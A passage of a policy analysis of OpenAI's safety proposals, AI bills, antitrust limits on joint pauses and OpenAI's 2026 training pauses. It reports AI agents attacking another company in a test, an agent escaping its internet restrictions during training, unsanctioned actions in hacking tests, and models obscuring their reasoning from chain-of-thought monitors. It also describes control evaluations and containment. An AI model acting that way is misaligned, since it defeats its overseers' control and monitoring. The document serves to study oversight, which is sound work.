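OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills, and Lehane attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities". This is consistent with the November 2025 post, which recommended minimal regulation only for AI at around the level of that time. It also shows the drawback of not setting a threshold, because OpenAI itself decided when AI had passed that level.

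Congress was slower. In mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a consensus as elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation. By 4 December there were three serious proposals, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, in a version revised by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
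- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before the release of an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, which OpenAI's proposal would not. None would override stronger state laws, although the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act presented it in July as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

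OpenAI's point about speed still stands. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those provisions wouldn't apply until July 2028, four months after OpenAI hopes to have a fully autonomous AI researcher. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The executive branch is still faster, but companies can't plan around its rules if one phone call may change them.

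### What AI resilience would consist of

OpenAI called AI resilience "essential" whichever view of AI is right. It used cybersecurity as its model and listed five parts of that field, but did not say what the AI equivalent of each would be. Later proposals from OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation suggest some equivalents.

| Part of cybersecurity | Nearest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Software | AI tools that find and repair flaws, and filters that stop a model from helping an attacker |
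| Encryption protocols | Protection against theft of model weights, but nothing comparable for a model's behaviour |
| Standards | Common safety tests, and auditors who meet set requirements |
| Monitoring systems | Incident reports, checks on what models do inside labs, and early detection of disease outbreaks |
| Emergency response teams | Plans for containing a dangerous model, and medical supplies for an outbreak |

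Encryption has no close equivalent in AI. It lets people send a message safely across a network they do not trust, because breaking it would take an attacker an impractical amount of computing. Nobody can offer a similar assurance that a model will behave well. OpenAI's list also omits laws, which help make the internet usable. Trump's June order, for instance, directs prosecutors to prioritise enforcing existing computer-crime laws against people who hack with AI.

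The OpenAI Foundation has started to fund some of this work. In 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience in four areas: engineered pandemics, the security of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In biology it prefers defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, since nobody knows which one an attacker would choose. In cybersecurity it plans to help organisations that cannot afford to protect themselves. OpenAI itself published a cyber action plan in April 2026. Its June proposals cite the plan for examples of how AI can help trusted defenders spot threats earlier and respond faster.

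These are sensible things to fund under either view of AI. But some kinds of resilience help under one view and hurt under the other, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. They favour open models and wide access because defenders then have good tools and no single failure is catastrophic. If a model could become an uncontrollable superintelligence, giving everyone a copy would be extremely dangerous. OpenAI's claim that resilience is essential in either case is right about air filters and incident reports, but it does not settle who should have the most powerful models.

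Speed is a more basic problem for the analogy, and the Foundation itself calls it the "one critical difference" from earlier technologies. It says people took millennia to build resilience to fire and decades to build resilience to electricity, but have only years to do so for AI. Cybersecurity also took decades to build, and much of it came from engineers repairing what attackers had broken.

That process can be quick once it exists. Suppose researchers using AI find a critical flaw in a programming language that much of the web depends on. The developers could write a fix in days and distribute it worldwide at almost no cost, and websites could temporarily restrict visitors without lasting damage.

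Attackers using AI might still exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automated searches for flaws to favour defenders. The number of flaws known to have been exploited grew slowly in the first half of 2026, which is consistent with that view. But these repairs are quick only because software is easy to copy and replace.

The analogy with cybersecurity fails when it comes to recovering from a biological attack. Nobody can patch an engineered virus as they would software, and a vaccine comes too late for people who have already died. Stolen model weights pose a similar problem, because the owner cannot recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing defences against bioterrorism, such as restricting dangerous materials, also work when the attacker has AI. That is true of defences that prevent an attack, but these do not make recovery any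 easier.

Societies have usually built such defences after a disaster. The United States created its Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and what investigators learned made flying safer for later passengers. A superintelligence that escaped human control might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Defences against harms like that have to be ready before the first failure, and OpenAI did not say who should check that they are.

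## Shared safety standards and whether to slow down

OpenAI doubted that ordinary regulation could do much about superintelligence, so a lot depended on whether frontier labs would voluntarily agree on safety standards and slow down if necessary.

### A building code without an inspector

OpenAI's November 2025 post said that building codes and fire standards "have saved countless lives". They have done so partly because they are law. An inspector visits the site, and if the wiring is dangerous, the city can stop the work, fine the builder or keep tenants out. OpenAI proposed no inspector or penalty, so a lab that failed or quietly skipped an agreed test would have risked only its reputation.

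OpenAI suggested only one standard, for AI control evaluations, and it is still a sensible place to start. In these tests, people or another AI act as a model trying to get around its safeguards, and the lab counts how many attempts succeed. Another lab can repeat such a test, unlike a general promise to be careful. The main weakness is that the safeguards look stronger than they are if the attackers are less skilled than the model, which becomes more likely as models improve.

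Labs were already cooperating a little. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose six members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The members have agreed to share safety information but have published very little about how the agreement works. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went further and ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. This is a useful precedent because each company let a direct rival look for faults. But as Felstead points out, they tested only models that were already public, so the tests could not have stopped a dangerous release.

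In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had helped found the Appia Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can use to check models and companies. These third parties would act somewhat like inspectors, but OpenAI did not say what would happen to a lab that failed a check, and did not mention control evaluations.

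OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations is more specific. In it, OpenAI asks evaluators to disclose which system they tested, what tools the system could use, how they drew out its abilities and how they checked the results. These details matter because a dangerous model can look harmless if it is tested with too few tools.

Fortune (2026) reported that by September OpenAI had introduced tools to alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and that Anthropic had built a similar tool. Either company could drop the practice at any time, though. Lehane conceded in September that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks.

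### Why labs cannot simply agree to pause

A stronger standard would specify when labs should stop, but US competition law makes it risky for them to agree to one. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against the harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright, whatever their purpose. These normally include agreements to restrict output. Labs that agreed to delay their models would be restricting output, even if they did it to prevent a catastrophe.

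Felstead applied antitrust law to a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a lab pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other labs pause similar work, and they all resume only once they meet certain safety thresholds. A lab that pauses on its own runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement with anyone, but a contract between labs to pause together carries considerable risk. Labs could instead each sign up with the same outside auditor and promise to pause whenever any lab's model fails. One lab's failure would still hold back its rivals' products, but if the tests were independent and objective, a court might be willing to weigh the benefits. A legally required pause would not violate antitrust law.

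Even a weak antitrust case could deter labs from cooperating, since private companies can sue as well as the government. OpenAI did not mention this problem when it asked labs to share ways of reducing race dynamics. Shared tests probably carry less legal risk than a joint pause, because US antitrust law already treats standards bodies more leniently. This may be one reason labs have cooperated more on testing than on slowing down.

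### What OpenAI said about slowing down

OpenAI wrote that studying safety "can help" the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. It did not commit itself to slowing down, alone or with others, and it did not say who would make the decision or what findings would be a reason to slow down.

OpenAI had once promised more in its charter, where it committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead noted that OpenAI had not defined "close" or said what sort of project would qualify, so nobody can tell when the promise applies. Keeping it might also break antitrust law, because OpenAI would need an agreement with the competitor it was helping.

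The November post's condition for superintelligence is firmer, but it covers only deployment. This leaves a large gap for recursive self-improvement, because an AI that does AI research can do all of its work inside the lab without being released to customers.

### Can a lab find out along the way?

OpenAI staff had to defend this passage in December 2025, when the company launched a blog for informal alignment research. In the opening post, *Hello World*, OpenAI wrote that it researches how to develop and deploy increasingly capable AI, "in particular AI capable of recursive self-improvement". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected there that it was sad to see this stated as the goal. Habryka had hoped that at least the safety team would try to determine whether such AI can be built safely, and argue strongly against building it if it can't.

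Someone from OpenAI thanked Habryka and replied that the company should not do this at all if it could not do it safely. They quoted the November passage on slowing down, and OpenAI added that passage to the blog post as a footnote. The current version of the line Habryka quoted includes the word "safely", which was not in his quotation. The reply went further than the November passage, in which OpenAI had ruled out only unsafe deployment.

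Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that two former OpenAI employees also criticised the blog post. Steven Adler found it terrifying that OpenAI might develop a system like this without being able to control it, and wanted a commitment not to build one. Miles Brundage said that AI companies had not explained what recursive self-improvement means, why it is good or why the higher risks are justified.

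An OpenAI safety researcher then gave Habryka a better answer, which separated the question of whether the company's present path looks safe so far from whether any version of recursive self-improvement would be safe. The researcher thought experiments could answer the first question, and that testing one particular approach was the best way to learn about the rest. OpenAI could measure problems as they came up and try to fix them. If the fixes kept failing, it could publish the evidence and make the most convincing case for stopping. The researcher admitted this was riskier than settling the matter in advance but considered it more practical, and asked Habryka what OpenAI's safety researchers should do instead.

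In March 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a reply to this kind of reasoning, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It was written by a single author, who does not speak for the whole institute. It concerns a different OpenAI document, in which the company said that it learns about safety by deploying its models step by step. The author argued that if there is a decent chance of superintelligence causing human extinction, uncertainty is a reason to wait, and that scientists have no duty to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone.

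The author compared OpenAI's talk of uncertainty to a 1954 tobacco advertisement that questioned the link between smoking and cancer. The comparison is a bit unfair, since OpenAI calls the risks of its own product potentially catastrophic. The argument about thresholds is much better. OpenAI hopes to build an AI capable enough to help solve alignment, but such an AI might also be capable enough to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows which level of capability comes first or how far apart the two are, so a lab that studies safety along the way could pass the dangerous level before it has learned what it needs.

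But waiting also holds back some safety research. *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example. Reasoning models work through a problem in words before they answer, and OpenAI checks those words for signs of bad intentions. It tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Researchers could hardly have developed this method before reasoning models existed, so a lab that had stopped earlier would not have it.

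Pachocki also reported that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without putting their reasoning into words. Pachocki hopes to fix some of this, but wrote that the results of large training runs become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. This is a problem for the researcher's plan, because a lab can learn along the way only while it can see what its models are doing.

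Another flaw in the plan is that if one approach to recursive self-improvement keeps failing its tests, this shows only that the one approach is unsafe. The company can always try another and never conclude that nobody should build recursively self-improving AI. To prevent this, somebody would have to say beforehand what kind of failure would justify that conclusion.

On the other hand, the researcher had said that OpenAI could publish evidence against its own path, and Pachocki's essay did some of that.

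### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It said it did this because its agents had attacked another company during a test, and because early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no end date.

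The evidence about Astra matters for the dispute with Habryka because it concerned what a model might be able to do, before it had harmed anyone outside. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI stressed its new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. Altman wrote on X that the company had always said it would act if capabilities seemed to be "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be right, but OpenAI gave both reasons together, so outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence about Astra would have led to the new measures without the attack.

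OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if its monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. The rule is far more definite than anything in the November post, but it applies to one training run or test at a time. It would not require OpenAI to slow down if every run went smoothly but the models were improving too fast.

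The August pause does not seem to have slowed OpenAI's research much overall. Fortune reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025.

On 20 September an agent in training got past the restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The monitoring worked, raising an alarm within 15 minutes that reached human reviewers three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

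Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. OpenAI had said that before resuming it would confirm that it had closed the gap, then attack its own system to look for others. Both conditions are about containing the model. Yet 北京商报 reported that the agent had escaped even though its training already penalised this kind of escape. OpenAI planned to start a new run with extra alignment measures, but it did not require proof that they worked before resuming.

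Other labs had similar problems. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic said in August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But it froze some of its training environments, suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work, 北京商报 reported. OpenAI's pause went furthest, and a lab that stops its main training while a rival continues risks falling behind.

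### Who could slow everyone down?

Between the two pauses, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety bars existed. He wanted these bars to eventually become mandatory for continued development, and outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them. This would add the inspector and penalty missing from OpenAI's November 2025 recommendations.

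Yet Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that this did not mean he thought the research community as a whole should greatly accelerate such work. He is describing a race from inside it. His strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that the world needs them to defend against other people's AI. Every lab can make the same argument about the others, and Pachocki warned that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

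Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, said in response to the essay that it is hard to rely on every lab to slow down when it needs to. Carroll thought the industry was just waiting for the next incident without shared safety standards and a way for outsiders to see whether labs meet them.

Three days after the essay, Lehane called for shared standards on when to slow or stop. He wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening yet and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". This is close to what Habryka had asked for nine months earlier. It goes further than the November post because it covers trying to build such AI as well as deploying it.

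Lehane's and Pachocki's statements are consistent only if there is a clear line between AI that does research under human supervision, which OpenAI is trying to build, and AI that improves itself without supervision. OpenAI's target of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 is very close to that line. Lehane asked governments to develop common ways of measuring progress towards the line, but did not say what evidence would show that crossing it was safe.

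Anthropic called for a global pause in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By late September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for slower development, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). That same week, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". A legal requirement would be the safest way for competing labs to pause together. Without one, each lab has to decide for itself, and OpenAI told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again.
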